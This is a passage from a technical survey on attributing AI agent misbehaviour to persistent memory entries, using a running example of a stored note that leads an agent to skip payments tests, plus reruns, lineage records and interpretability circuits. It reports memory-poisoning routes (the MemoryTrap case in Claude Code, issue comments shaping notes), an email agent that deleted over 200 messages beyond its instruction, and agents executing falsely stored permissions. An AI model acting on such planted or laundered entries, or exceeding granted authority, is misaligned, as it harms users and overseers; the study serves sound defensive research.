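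The cases also had short answers that a judge could check against a known solution. To trace the payments bug, a developer would have to measure the skip rate instead of the share of correct answers, and run a full coding session for every test. The entries were deliberately false, so the results don't show how often agents' own notes overlap.

### Removing entries in groups

Subrahmanyam and Choudhary reduce the number of tests by removing whole blocks of entries at once. If the decision stays the same, their program, JointCore, discards the block without testing its members separately. Otherwise, it splits the block in half and tests each half. When a fixed rule made the decisions, JointCore took 11.13 tests per problem on average, compared with 30.00 for testing entries singly. With 64 entries, it took 14.14 tests instead of 64. Both methods always found the cheapest set of entries that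 preserved the decision. When four language models made the decisions, JointCore found that set only 50.6% of the time on average.

A set of entries that preserves the decision may leave out some of the decision's causes. In the payments example, JointCore would keep either the note or the summary and discard the other, so a developer who deleted only the entry it kept would still have the bug. It could also discard a note together with the correction that cancels it. Each comparison in the JointCore experiments gave a fixed yes or no, but if an agent skips the tests in 70% of runs, checking each block takes a batch of runs.

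A lineage record is a better basis for forming the groups. If it shows that the summary came from entry 41, the investigator can remove the entry and everything derived from it in a single arm. Comparing 20 runs with the group and 20 without it would then estimate the effect of 0.55. Two more arms, each with only one of the texts, would show whether the two texts are redundant. If the record is missing a link, an overlooked copy may stay in memory and hide the effect again.

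Where no lineage exists, similar wording may help find related entries, but it is weak evidence on its own. In poisoning tests by Tan and colleagues, a score for contradictions among similar entries did worse alone than replays did. With that score alone, 46% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded.

*MaxShapley* (2025) describes a method for AI search engines that avoids reruns. A model splits an answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. Only the best-scoring source in a set counts towards a point, so two copies of a source add no more than one, and exact Shapley values take little compute. But the scores measure how well a source's text supports the answer, and the model might have given the same answer without that source.

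### What logs alone can't settle

Collecting more logs cannot always replace these experiments. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, using a standard result from statistics. Suppose an investigator knows that one of two memory contents caused a behaviour and considers them equally likely beforehand. If both would produce the same observed data with the same probabilities, no analysis of those data has more than a 50% chance of identifying the cause.

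If the data would differ slightly, the limit depends on how much. The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, then every method of attribution satisfies:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong cause}) \geq \frac{1-\epsilon}{2}$$

Suppose the payments note and the summary are both in the context of every release session, and the agent follows one of them. It cites "known flaky" as its reason in 60% of sessions if it follows the note and in 50% if it follows the summary, and the logs don't differ in any other way. For one session, $\epsilon$ is 0.10, so the investigator will name the wrong text at least 45% of the time. More logs would help, because small differences add up over many sessions. If the two rates were equal, the error would stay at 50% no matter how many sessions were logged.

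Removing the note in an experiment lowers the skip rate to 0.15 if the agent follows only the note, but leaves it at 0.70 if the agent follows only the summary. Logs alone may not separate these cases, even when a model judge reads them. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), a judge examines tasks that an agent completed in all three runs without memory but failed with it. These results are evidence against the memory as a whole. The judge then picks the entry that "most directly produced the divergence" and lists any others involved, but if two entries contain the same advice, the log may give the judge no basis for choosing between them.

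Zou and colleagues also ran a removal test on memories that contained a harmful altered fact. They measured harm as the rise in the share of task requirements the agent failed to meet, compared with a clean memory. Removing the altered fact lowered this measure by 0.34, while removing a comparable but irrelevant fact lowered it by 0.02, with a 95% interval that included zero. The researchers already knew which fact they had altered, so the test confirmed a suspected cause. Finding an unknown cause would have meant testing many candidates, alone and in combination.

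## Finding out why the entry was stored

Reruns of session 57 measure the payments note's effect once it is in the context, but they don't show how it got into the store. The same sentence could have come from a developer's instruction, a stranger's opinion, the model's own conclusion or a careless summary, and a team should respond differently to each.

### Where the note could have come from

If the developer in session 12 typed "remember to skip the payments tests before releases", the agent in session 57 was following a real instruction, and the team should ask the developer whether it still applies before changing the note. The team should also compare the note with the developer's words, because a note can overstate what the user said. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which users supplied a claim in one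 session and the agents' notes sometimes stated it more confidently than the users had. Editing those notes made the agents rely on the claim less in later sessions.

If the advice came from the issue comment, someone outside the team has changed how the team ships software, perhaps without meaning to. The team then has reason to check everything else the agent stored from the same source.

If the comment only complained about the tests, the model must have added "skip them before release" itself. Deleting the note doesn't change how the model writes memories, so it may write a similar note the next time it reads about a flaky test.

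An automatic summariser can produce advice that neither the user nor the working agent gave. If the agent wrote "skip the payments tests today, the test server is down" and the summariser dropped "today" and the reason, a one-day exception became a standing rule. The team would then need to change the summariser's prompt or model. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites a case from February 2026 in which an email agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting while compressing its context, then deleted over 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review. A summariser that writes to a memory store can drop a condition in the same way.

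Lin and colleagues also list other agents as a source of memory entries. If another agent shared the entry, the investigator has to repeat the search in that agent's records.

A lineage record narrows down why an entry was stored before anyone reruns anything. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that the record also hold, for each write, a label for the authority behind the entry and the result of any check. The authority label alone may not reveal the origin. *ClawMMU* (2026) describes a memory system in which a derived entry gets the lowest authority among its inputs. The model counts as a lowest-authority input because outside text can steer what it writes. A note that the developer dictated and a note that the model invented would therefore both start at the same level, Evidence, unless the owner had approved them. An investigator would need the separate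 list of origins to tell them apart.

### Rerunning session 12

The investigator tests whether the issue comment was a source by restoring session 12 to the moment before the agent fetched it. Some runs continue with the original comment and others with an unrelated one of similar length. The investigator counts how many runs in each group store an equivalent note. Suppose 90% do so with the original comment and 5% without it. By the same reasoning as for session 57, at least 94% (85 out of every 90) of the runs that store the note after reading the original comment would not have stored it otherwise.

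As in session 57, a later starting point could hide the effect, because the agent may already have repeated the comment in its own messages. The same problem arises when a background job writes the notes. Rerunning only that job takes one model call and no tools, but the transcript it reads may contain both the comment and the agent's remarks about it.

A third group of runs can show which part of the comment mattered. If the comment advised skipping the tests, the investigator can remove that advice and leave the complaint. A storage rate that stays near 90% means the model reaches the same conclusion from the complaint alone, while a fall to 10% means it mostly passes on the commenter's advice.

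Removing the comment may also make no difference because the developer complained about the same tests in the chat. Two sources can hide each other's effect just as two copies of a note can, so the investigator may need to remove both.

### When two notes count as the same

The model will rarely write the same sentence twice, so the count depends on which entries are treated as equivalent. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) give their judge model a usable definition, under which an entry matches if it expresses the complete claim in any wording. An entry does not match if it is only on the same topic, states only part of the claim or gives a different concrete value.

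The complete claim in the payments note has three parts: it concerns the payments integration tests, it advises against running them, and it applies before a release. "Leave the payments suite out of release checks" matches this claim. "Payments tests are flaky" doesn't match because it lacks the advice, and "skip slow tests before release" refers to the wrong tests. "Skip the payments tests before release until the bug is closed" is harder to score because it contains all three parts but adds an end date, so the investigator should decide how to treat it before the runs begin.

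Zhan and colleagues' judge also checks whether a matching entry keeps the limits of its source. "A commenter suggests skipping the payments tests before release" contains the same recommendation as the original note but attributes it to a commenter. Counting such entries separately is safer because a later agent may treat them differently. The judge isn't told which system wrote the entries. In the payments reruns, it also shouldn't be told which runs contained the comment.

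Under a stricter definition, based on behaviour, two notes are equivalent if they produce the same skip rate in session 57. Testing every note this way would take too many sessions, but the investigator can test a few of the paraphrases to see whether the wording matters.

### Multiplying the two links

Let $w_1$ and $w_0$ be the rates at which session 12 stores the note with and without the comment, and let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the skip rates in session 57 with and without the note. The comment's effect on skipping through the note is then:

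$$(w_1 - w_0)(p_1 - p_0) = (0.90 - 0.05) \times (0.70 - 0.15) \approx 0.47$$

Working out both cases in full gives the same figure. With the comment, the agent skips the tests in $0.90 \times 0.70 + 0.10 \times 0.15 = 64.5\%$ of releases. Without it, the agent skips them in $0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.15 \approx 17.8\%$.

This calculation assumes that the comment affects the release only through this note. It would miss the other routes between the sessions, such as an edit to the release script, a warning the developer remembered or a second look at the issue tracker.

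It also assumes that the note's effect doesn't depend on how the note arose. The reruns of session 57 all used one wording, but other runs of session 12 would produce paraphrases, some of which might be less persuasive. The few notes written without the comment might come from runs in which the agent saw the tests fail, so they could include stronger evidence. Inserting several of the rerun notes into session 57 would check this.

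The note must also survive until session 57 and be retrieved. The 0.55 comes from runs with the note already in the context, so the product is correct only if every stored note gets that far. If only 80% survived the 44 sessions in between and were retrieved, the effect would fall to about 0.37. Lin and colleagues similarly point out that when experiments measure writing and later use separately, the rate at which a stored instruction takes effect is not the rate for the whole attack.

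The 0.47 is the product of two estimates, so it combines their errors. With 20 runs in each of the four groups, its approximate 95% interval is 0.23 to 0.70. Most of that uncertainty comes from session 57, so extra runs would reduce it more there than in session 12.

### Memory that grants permissions nobody gave

*EAL-Bench*, which Cerruti and colleagues released in September 2026, measures both links in a setting with known answers. One model, the writer, reads a company's message history and maintains a memory of who may do what. A second model, the executor, later receives a request and the memory, but not the history. A hidden ledger records the permissions that the history granted. The cases cover purchasing, cybersecurity and financial trading, and no attacker is involved.

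In one example, an approver allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a supplier and later limits the permission to lunches. A purchasing-system record then lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record has no authority to change the permission, but the writer adds the wider category to memory, and the executor places a $6,000 order for refreshments.

Seven models served as writers and two as executors. Some writers received the whole history at once, while others updated the memory after each block of messages without seeing earlier blocks again. The table shows how often executors carried out unauthorised requests, and how often the structured memory wrongly permitted them.

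| | Purchasing | Cybersecurity | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions, structured memory written at once | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unauthorised actions, free-text memory updated block by block | 16.5% | 6.1% | 22.0% |
| Unauthorised actions, structured memory updated block by block | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% |
| False permissions in that last memory | 25.9% | 10.5% | 45.4% |

When the structured memory contained a false permission, executors acted on it in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers replaced the memory with a correct one and repeated the request, the rate fell to 1 in 390. Nearly all of the harm therefore came from the writing stage, and changing the executor made little difference.

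Cerruti and colleagues multiply the rate of false permissions by the rate at which executors act on them. The product resembles the payments calculation, but it measures how often the whole failure occurs, while the 0.47 measures the difference that one comment makes. To attribute a false permission to a message, the researchers needed histories with and without that message.

They therefore generated 108 purchasing histories in matched groups of three. The histories in each group differed only in how many later messages repeated an outdated permission. The writers created false permissions for 0.5% of unauthorised requests when the history had no such messages, 17.5% when it had two and 13.4% when it had four. The messages clearly made the error more likely, but these results don't show that more repetition increases it further. The test resembles removing the issue comment from session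 12, except that each writer processed each history only once.

### Finding the update that went wrong

For each failure, Cerruti and colleagues looked for the first update after which the memory permitted a forbidden request and continued to do so until the end. Three judge models then labelled the writer's mistake, and a validation log recorded which updates the memory system had rejected.

In purchasing, 815 of the 819 failures in the main setting came from a writer adopting someone's restatement of a permission, but in cybersecurity, 503 of 529 failures came from rejected updates, which left in memory a permission that the writer had tried to remove or replace. A payments note could persist in the same way if the agent tried to delete it and the save failed. If the log stored only successful writes, the agent would appear to have decided to keep the note.

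Giving the writers the six most similar earlier messages along with each new block did not help. This suggests that the errors came more from the misleading message itself than from missing background. Someone investigating the payments note should probably examine session 12 before searching older sessions.

An agent's own records can also be the source of a stored entry. In another test, the researchers logged each of the executor's decisions and let the writer read the log. In one case, the executor had refused to place a $5,700 coffee order on its own authority and passed it to a person. The writer then stored a permission for that exact order, citing only the log entry. Across three rounds, writers produced 171 permissions that cited only such entries, compared with 4 when the log contained neutral notices. The rate of unauthorised actions ended only 2.7 percentage points above the control,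 so most of these false permissions probably had little effect on the requests tested.

The companies and requests in EAL-Bench are synthetic, and the analysis of false permissions covers only structured memory. Memory is also not always the weakest point. In a separate check, executors that read the full cybersecurity history themselves carried out 33.6% of the unauthorised requests, more than with any of the memories in the table.

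### Changing only who said it

Rerunning the session without the issue comment shows whether the model needed the comment to write the note. Another rerun can keep the wording of the advice but change who gives it, for example by moving it from the comment into a message from the developer. If the note appears equally often whether the advice comes from the comment or the developer, the model is ignoring who gave it.

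Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations on this principle. In one pair, the user mentions in one conversation that their home city is Asterhaven, and in the other a tool returns a third party's report saying the same thing. The researchers tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models. On average, the models stored the claim in 61.5% of cases when the user had stated it, and in 26.0% when it came only from a tool or the assistant. But they recorded about two thirds of the claims they stored from a tool or the assistant with more authority than the source had, for example as "The user's home city is Asterhaven".

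When a stored sentence doesn't name its source, a later agent can't tell whether the source permitted the action. Agents given such a sentence took the matching action in 50.3% of the cases where the source didn't permit it and 49.4% of those where it did. The study used the same wording in both cases, so nearly equal rates were expected. When the sentence named its source, the rates were 40.5% and 53.6%, so the agents took some account of the source but still often acted without permission.

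In their July 2026 audit, *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues studied how agents respond to source labels. They added one statement to each of 450 tasks in which the agent had to choose its next action, and changed only whether the statement was labelled trusted or untrusted. Across five open-weight models, the label changed the chosen tool or one of its settings in 5.4% of comparisons when the statement conflicted with the right action, and in 1.7% when it supported that action.

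Relabelling a conflicting statement as untrusted corrected 4.0% of the choices and made 1.2% wrong. Untrusted statements still influenced the models. The error rate was 6.7% with no added statement, 9.5% with an untrusted conflicting one and 12.2% with a trusted one. The labels were words in the prompt, and Liao and colleagues deliberately included conflicting evidence, so these figures don't estimate how often deployed agents make such mistakes. The audit also measured actions, not memory writes, but it suggests that marking the payments note "from an outside commenter" would reduce its influence without removing it.

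### A documented case in Claude Code

Outside content has reached the persistent memory of at least one commercial agent. In the Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler discusses MemoryTrap, a method of compromising Claude Code's memory. His team disclosed the problem, which has since been fixed. Habler says attacker-controlled content reached the memory and other places that the agent treats as trusted instructions, and could shape later behaviour from there.

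The interview gives no success rates, so it shows that the route existed but not how often it would have worked. It also illustrates a weakness of the chain calculation. If the payments comment had reached both a memory file and a file of standing instructions, removing the memory note would measure only part of the comment's effect.

### Whether the model meant to store it

A model intended to store an entry, in a weak sense, if it called a memory tool to save it, which we can check in the log. The stronger claim is that the model stored the payments note so that later sessions would skip the tests. If so, it would have written something else had it expected the note to have no such effect.

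Researchers could test this by rerunning session 12 and, in some runs, stating in the standing instructions that the release system always runs every test, whatever the agent does. If the model still saves the advice in 90% of those runs, the expected effect on releases probably didn't drive the decision. If the rate falls sharply, the model at least took that effect into account, but it may simply have left out advice that had become useless, which is good note-taking. Showing that it wanted to avoid the tests would take further evidence, such as the model editing the release script after failing to save the note.

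A stored entry can differ from what the writer planned to store. In one EAL-Bench case, a security officer cancelled a permission on one machine and issued a new one on another. The writer planned the correct update, but the memory system rejected both attempts to save it, and an executor later used the old permission. Someone who saw only the memory might conclude that the writer had chosen to keep the old permission.

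A pattern across many entries is better evidence of motive than a single entry. If a writer were trying to give agents more freedom, its mistakes should mostly add permissions. In the test with the agent's own log, writers did add false permissions, but in cybersecurity they also ended with fewer genuine ones, 4.4 per history compared with 5.8 in the control. That looks more like misreading than an attempt to gain authority, although it doesn't rule out a motive in any single case.

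Secrecy would be another sign, since a model that wanted to hide its purpose might write different notes when it believed someone was evaluating it. Cerruti and colleagues found that cues suggesting evaluation had small and inconsistent effects on the models writing notes, but their tasks gave those models no obvious reason to hide anything. A model's stated reason for saving a note is weak evidence for the same reasons that its explanation of an action is. Activations recorded while the model writes the note could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what it reports.

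## What activations show when memory is written and read

A team that has its model's weights can examine the write decision without asking the model to explain it. Activations depend on the weights and the text in the context, so if the lineage record holds the full prompt from session 12, the team can run that prompt through the same model and get nearly the same activations. Interpreting them is harder, because few of the numbers mean anything on their own.

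In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to interpret activations at all three stages of memory use. They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and repeated the central tests on Gemma-3 models with 1 and 4 billion. Most of the experiments use Mem0, and some use A-MEM. The conversations come from LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about things a user said in earlier sessions.

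### One word from each call

Mem0 calls the model separately for the write, manage and read stages, with a different prompt for each. The manage call returns one word: ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. A separate embedding model handles retrieval, so the study doesn't trace that step.

For each call, the researchers supply the beginning of the reply and try to explain the next word, which is much easier than explaining a whole reply. If the conversation contains "I'm planning a trip to Hawaii", the supplied write reply ends at "User", and the model continues with the fact. The supplied manage reply ends just before the decision. However, the supplied write reply already contains Mem0's command to save facts, while in normal use the model could have saved nothing from the session. The experiments therefore leave out the choice of whether to save anything, which is half of a write decision.

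A team investigating the payments note would be more interested in a later word. It could supply the reply up to "payments integration tests are flaky;" and examine why "skip" comes next. Mao and colleagues didn't try this, but the method doesn't seem limited to the first word.

### From activations to a graph

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the result for each token separately. In session 57, attention would carry information from the payments note to the point where the model writes its test command.

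The numbers inside an MLP are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated computations. A transcoder is a separate network that researchers train to imitate one MLP, using many more numbers, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. Each of these numbers is a feature. Because so few are active at once, a feature often responds to something recognisable, such as first-person pronouns. Given the MLP's input $\mathbf{h}$, the transcoder computes features $\mathbf{z}$ and an approximation $\mathbf{h}'$ of the MLP's output:

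$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative values into zeros, and the $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ terms are the transcoder's weights. In Qwen-3 8B, $\mathbf{h}$ has 4,096 numbers and $\mathbf{z}$ has 163,840. When a transcoder replaced each MLP, the most probable next token matched the original model's on at least 97% of test prompts, averaged over the three stages.

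The researchers next trace which features led to the chosen word. An attribution graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features and the candidate output words. Each arrow's weight is the direct contribution of one node to another. To calculate these weights, the researchers keep the attention pattern (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the factors that rescale the numbers between layers fixed at their values from the original run. The remaining links are then linear, so doubling a feature doubles its contribution to the next one, and one pass backwards from the output word gives all the contributions. The researchers keep the 4,096 most influential features and prune the graph until the remaining nodes account for 80% of the influence.

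Each graph describes a single prompt, so Mao and colleagues made 200 graphs for each call at each Qwen model size and looked for features that recurred. They used only cases where a judge model rated the result correct. They call the recurring features and the paths between them a circuit.

In the Hawaii example, the 8B model's write circuit runs through a layer 22 feature active on "I", and then a layer 28 feature active on "planning", to a cluster of about ten features around layer 34. The researchers checked these labels on graphs they had set aside. The layer 22 feature matched a first-person word in 33 of 37 cases, and the layer 28 feature matched "plan" or "planning" in 12 of 15. The cluster was connected to 96 different kinds of content word.

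These labels describe how the model builds a sentence from what the user said. None of them represents a reason for saving the fact or an expected effect on a later session, so they can't show whether the model stored the payments note to avoid the tests.

### Switching features off

An attribution graph describes a simplified copy of the model, so the researchers also test it by intervention. They set the circuit's top ten features to zero, which is called ablation, and measure how much the probability of the original word changes. Removing almost any ten features could have some effect. As a control, they therefore ablate randomly chosen active features from the same layers and position, repeat this with five sets, and average the results. The causal gap is the difference between the two average changes in probability:

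$$\text{causal gap} = \left|\,\overline{\Delta p}_{\text{circuit}} - \overline{\Delta p}_{\text{random}}\,\right|$$

For the manage call in the 0.6B model, ablating the circuit lowered the probability of the chosen decision by 0.209 on average. Ablating random features as a control raised it by 0.050, so the gap between the two effects is 0.259, about a fifth of which comes from the control.

The table gives the gaps under Mem0. The intervals for Qwen-3 come from 60 prompts per cell that the researchers held out of the feature search.

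| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 (−0.003 to 0.011) | 0.259 (0.198 to 0.321) | 0.012 (−0.005 to 0.029) |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 (0.601 to 0.789) | 0.417 (0.341 to 0.492) | 0.374 (0.264 to 0.484) |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.224 (0.131 to 0.318) | 0.172 (0.108 to 0.237) | 0.142 (0.085 to 0.200) |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.351 (0.271 to 0.432) | 0.048 (0.021 to 0.075) | 0.146 (0.094 to 0.198) |
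| Gemma-3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In the smallest Qwen model, only the manage circuit has a detectable effect. The write and read circuits appear at 4B, and the order is similar in Gemma. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can route memories before they can reliably extract or use the facts in them. In one example, the 0.6B model compared a stored memory with an unrelated new fact, chose UPDATE and overwrote the memory, while the 8B model chose NONE. A team that uses a small model to tidy its memory store could lose entries this way, and each loss would appear in the log as an ordinary update.

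The size of the gap is a poor guide to a model's ability. The 0.6B model has no detectable write circuit, yet fact recall was 54% when it ran the whole Mem0 system. The 14B model has the smallest manage gap of the four, and Mao and colleagues attribute this to computation spread over more features than the ten they ablate. A gap may also be small because the transcoder misses some of the model's computation.

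The size of the gaps also depends on the choice of transcoder. When the researchers used another variant for Gemma-3 4B, the write gap fell from 0.29 to 0.20 and the read gap from 0.33 to 0.22. The Qwen results use one variant for the 0.6B and 14B models and another for the 4B and 8B models, so differences in gap size between those pairs are hard to interpret. The order in which the circuits appear is better supported, because it is the same in Gemma-3.

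That order may reflect the form of the reply more than memory. Mem0's manage call has four possible answers, while a fact can be almost any sentence. A-MEM's write call returns keywords, a short context and tags, and already has a sizeable gap at 0.6B. Mao and colleagues therefore claim the order only for Mem0, and suggest that a small model can learn to choose among a few options before it can produce open-ended content.

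### Features that writing and reading share

In the 8B model, the cluster around layer 34, which Mao and colleagues call a hub, appears in both the write and read circuits. Of the 30 most recurrent features in each circuit, writing and reading share about six, reading and managing share five, and writing and managing share three. Because the difference between six and five is small, the stronger evidence that writing and reading form a distinct pair comes from the 14B model, where they share five features and writing and managing share none.

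To find out what the hub carries, the researchers copied the activations of its top ten features from one read prompt (the donor) into an unrelated one (the recipient). In the 8B model, this changed the most probable next word in 110 of 200 cases, while copying other features from the same layers changed none. But the new prediction was never the donor's answer. If the donor's memory contained "Tesla Model 3", for example, the model might stop predicting the recipient's answer, but it did not predict "Tesla" instead. The model seems to need the hub to produce an answer from the supplied text, while the answer itself is carried some other way or in a form that ten features don't capture. In the 14B model, copying the hub features changed only 10 of 200 predictions.

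A second experiment tested whether the hub controls how much the model relies on its memory. The researchers wrote 200 general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, and gave the model a memory that supported the known answer, one that contradicted it, or none. Let $\mathbf{z}$ stand for the hub's activations in each case. The difference between having a memory and not having one is:

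$$\mathbf{d} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{z}_{\text{support}} + \mathbf{z}_{\text{conflict}}\right) - \mathbf{z}_{\text{null}}$$

They then added or subtracted multiples of $\mathbf{d}$ in prompts with a contradicting memory, and measured the log-probability of the memory's answer minus that of the trained answer. In the 14B model, subtracting $\mathbf{d}$ moved the model towards its trained answer and adding $\mathbf{d}$ moved it towards the memory. In the 8B model, subtracting $\mathbf{d}$ also moved the model towards its trained answer, but adding it had little effect. In the 4B model, both adding and subtracting $\mathbf{d}$ reduced reliance on the memory.

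Mao and colleagues argue that memory prompts use the hub differently from other prompts. They put the same facts in an ordinary passage and recomputed the direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0.94 was the highest value possible given sampling noise. Only the memory direction had a large effect on the model's answers, shifting the measure by −2.30, compared with +0.32 for the passage direction.

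The −2.30 result is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment. Adding $\mathbf{d}$ at full strength moved the 8B model slightly towards the memory in the first experiment, by 0.10, but far away from it in the second. The prompts may differ, but until someone explains the change of sign, the evidence for a special memory direction is weak.

The resemblance between the two directions is better supported and probably more useful for tracing. Mao and colleagues write that the hub already exists in the "base model", meaning the same model without the memory wording in its prompt. The model appears to handle a retrieved note largely as it handles any other text in its context. Evidence from A-MEM also suggests this, since the most prominent hub feature is among the top five in all three of its stages, including the manage stage, where the model rewrites notes as well as choosing an action.

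### Strengthening the features

If these features help the model extract and use facts, strengthening them might repair a weak memory. The researchers multiplied the main write and read features by up to ten while the full Mem0 system ran. With the 8B model, fact recall rose from 90.0% to 93.2% at five times the normal strength and fell to 24.0% when they set the features to zero. This drop is the study's strongest evidence that the features matter for the whole system as well as for one word.

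The other sizes behaved less predictably. The 4B model's recall was 83.8% at normal feature strength, 21.8% at five times that strength and 86.6% at ten times. Setting the features to zero lowered its recall by only about four percentage points, although its write circuit has the largest causal gap in the table. With the 14B model, setting them to zero raised recall from 92.2% to 96.8%. Altering random features instead changed recall by less than one point at every size, so noise alone is unlikely to explain these results. An effect on the first word of a reply therefore doesn't predict what happens when the model writes and reads whole entries.

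### Naming the stage that failed

Mao and colleagues found more practical use in reading the circuits than in changing them. They ran Mem0 with the 8B model on all 500 LongMemEval questions and kept the 193 answers that overlapped least with the correct ones. In 76 cases, the write stage failed because the correct fact never entered the store. In 38, a manage decision corrupted or overwrote the fact. The other 79 were read failures, in which the fact was in the store but the model still answered wrongly.

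Their diagnostic works entirely within the read call. It has a bank of 30 features for each stage, taken from the layers typical of that stage's circuit. It rebuilds the read prompt with the same store and retrieved entries, and records the probability $p_{\text{intact}}$ of the answer's first token. Then it ablates one bank at a time. For stage $o$, the drop in probability is:

$$d_o = p_{\text{intact}} - p_{\text{ablated}}^{(o)}$$

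The diagnostic selects the stage whose bank, when removed, most reduces the probability of the wrong answer's first token. Suppose that probability is 0.60 with all three banks, 0.52 without the write bank, 0.31 without the manage bank and 0.45 without the read bank. The diagnostic would select the manage stage. This takes four runs of one prompt. Unlike MemTrace, it doesn't need the correct answer, although someone has to know that the answer given was wrong.

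The diagnostic infers a write failure from the later read call and never examines the write call itself. By then the write call has finished, and its activations aren't part of the read call's computation. The diagnostic relies on a pattern in the read call, where a wrong answer tends to depend on different features according to which stage failed.

| Method | Needs labelled failures for training | Correct stage, 193 failures |
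|---|---|---|
| Circuit diagnostic | no | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek model reading the trace | no | 73.1% |
| Classifier trained on raw activations (a probe) | yes | 67.4% |
| Classifier trained on pipeline data | yes | 63.4% |
| Uncertainty of each stage's output | no | 51.5% |
| Always naming the most common stage | no | 51.0% |
| Rules based on the answer's text | no | 45.4% |

The lead over the DeepSeek judge is six cases, with 147 correct verdicts to 141. On a standard test for paired results, that lead would be statistically significant only if one method was right and the other wrong on fewer than about ten of the 193 cases. Methods that work so differently probably disagree more often than that, so it's safer to treat them as equally accurate. The 17-case lead over the probe is more convincing.

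The 51.0% for always naming the most common stage can't be right for these cases, because the most common stage, reading, accounts for 79 of 193 failures, or 40.9%. The appendix repeats both the 51.0% and the class counts without reconciling them. Leaving out the manage failures would give 79 of 155, or 51.0%, but that doesn't explain the other figures. The four lowest scores in the table all match whole numbers of cases out of 194 (123, 100, 99 and 88), but none matches a whole number out of 193. These four scores may come from an earlier set of failures with a different mix of stages. The judge and probe scores don't have this problem, since both fit 193 cases.

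The labels limit what the scores can mean. Some come directly from the contents of the store, and others come from a judge model. The judge agreed with people on 84% of a sample from LongMemEval, 82% from LoCoMo and 79% from MemoryAgentBench, another benchmark. If the human labels are right, even a perfect diagnostic would match only about 79% of the judge's labels on MemoryAgentBench. The diagnostic scored 72.5% there and 68.3% on LoCoMo, both without selecting new features.

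The verdicts varied in reliability. At 8B, "write" was right in 59 of 67 cases and "read" in 59 of 74, but "manage" was right in only 29 of 52. A team that rewrote its update prompt after every "manage" verdict would be fixing the wrong stage almost half the time.

Accuracy also depends on the model and the number of entries retrieved. It was 57.1% with the 4B model, 76.2% with the 8B and 70.4% with the 14B. Mao and colleagues think the 14B model's computation is too spread out for banks of 30 features. With the 8B model, the default of five retrieved entries gave the best score of any setting they tried, and retrieving ten for the manage or read stage lowered accuracy to about 66%. The leading commercial agents use much larger models with far longer contexts, and outside teams usually have neither the weights nor transcoders for those models.

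The three labels leave out a common kind of failure. If the fact is in the store but the search doesn't return it, the case counts as a read failure, even though the model never saw the fact. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* tests three methods of writing memories and three methods of searching them on LoCoMo. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% across search methods but differed by only 3 to 8 points across writing methods, and failures arose most often in retrieval. A team that sees a "read" label may therefore examine the model when it should be examining the search. Checking the log for the missing entry takes a minute and doesn't require activations.

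The payments note could also have caused the bug without containing an error, which is a problem for MemTrace too. In that case, no stage would have failed in Mao and colleagues' sense, but the diagnostic would still identify one as the failure because it always selects the stage with the largest drop.

### What fixed attention leaves out

In session 57, the context contained entries 41 and 12, and the agent acted on entry 41. An attribution graph could show information flowing from the words of entry 41 to the test command. It couldn't show why the model drew more on entry 41 than on entry 12, because that depends on the attention pattern, which the method takes as given. The prompts that Mao and colleagues traced were also only 45 to 65 tokens long, so they could hold few competing entries. The graphs do show that the model uses what it reads, since memory text accounted for 62% of the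 total attribution in the 8B model's read circuit.

Studies of conflicts between supplied text and trained knowledge look at attention more directly. Many of them use "memory" for what a model learned in training, nearly the opposite of what it means for agents. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict: between the context and trained knowledge, between pieces of context, and within trained knowledge. If a model has learned to run every test before a release, the payments note creates the first kind. A later note that the tests are stable would create the second.

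Models usually follow a single supplied text when it conflicts with their trained answer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models did so in 94% to 100% of cases, and their certainty about the trained answer made little difference. If instructions work like factual claims, an agent that finds one note about the payments tests and nothing against it will probably follow the note. The same paper cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which six models disregarded their trained answer in more than 60% of cases after reading an irrelevant passage. The mere presence of a note may therefore weaken a good habit, which is another reason to include a group of reruns with an unrelated note.

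Attention and MLPs may have opposing effects when a note conflicts with what the model learned in training. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) studied models that take both images and text, using images that conflicted with common sense. Attention favoured what the image showed, while the MLPs reinforced trained knowledge. A small group of attention heads (units within a layer that each gather information from other tokens) in the upper layers determined which prevailed. If agents process notes in the same way, a method that traces only MLP features may miss much of what makes a note prevail over training.

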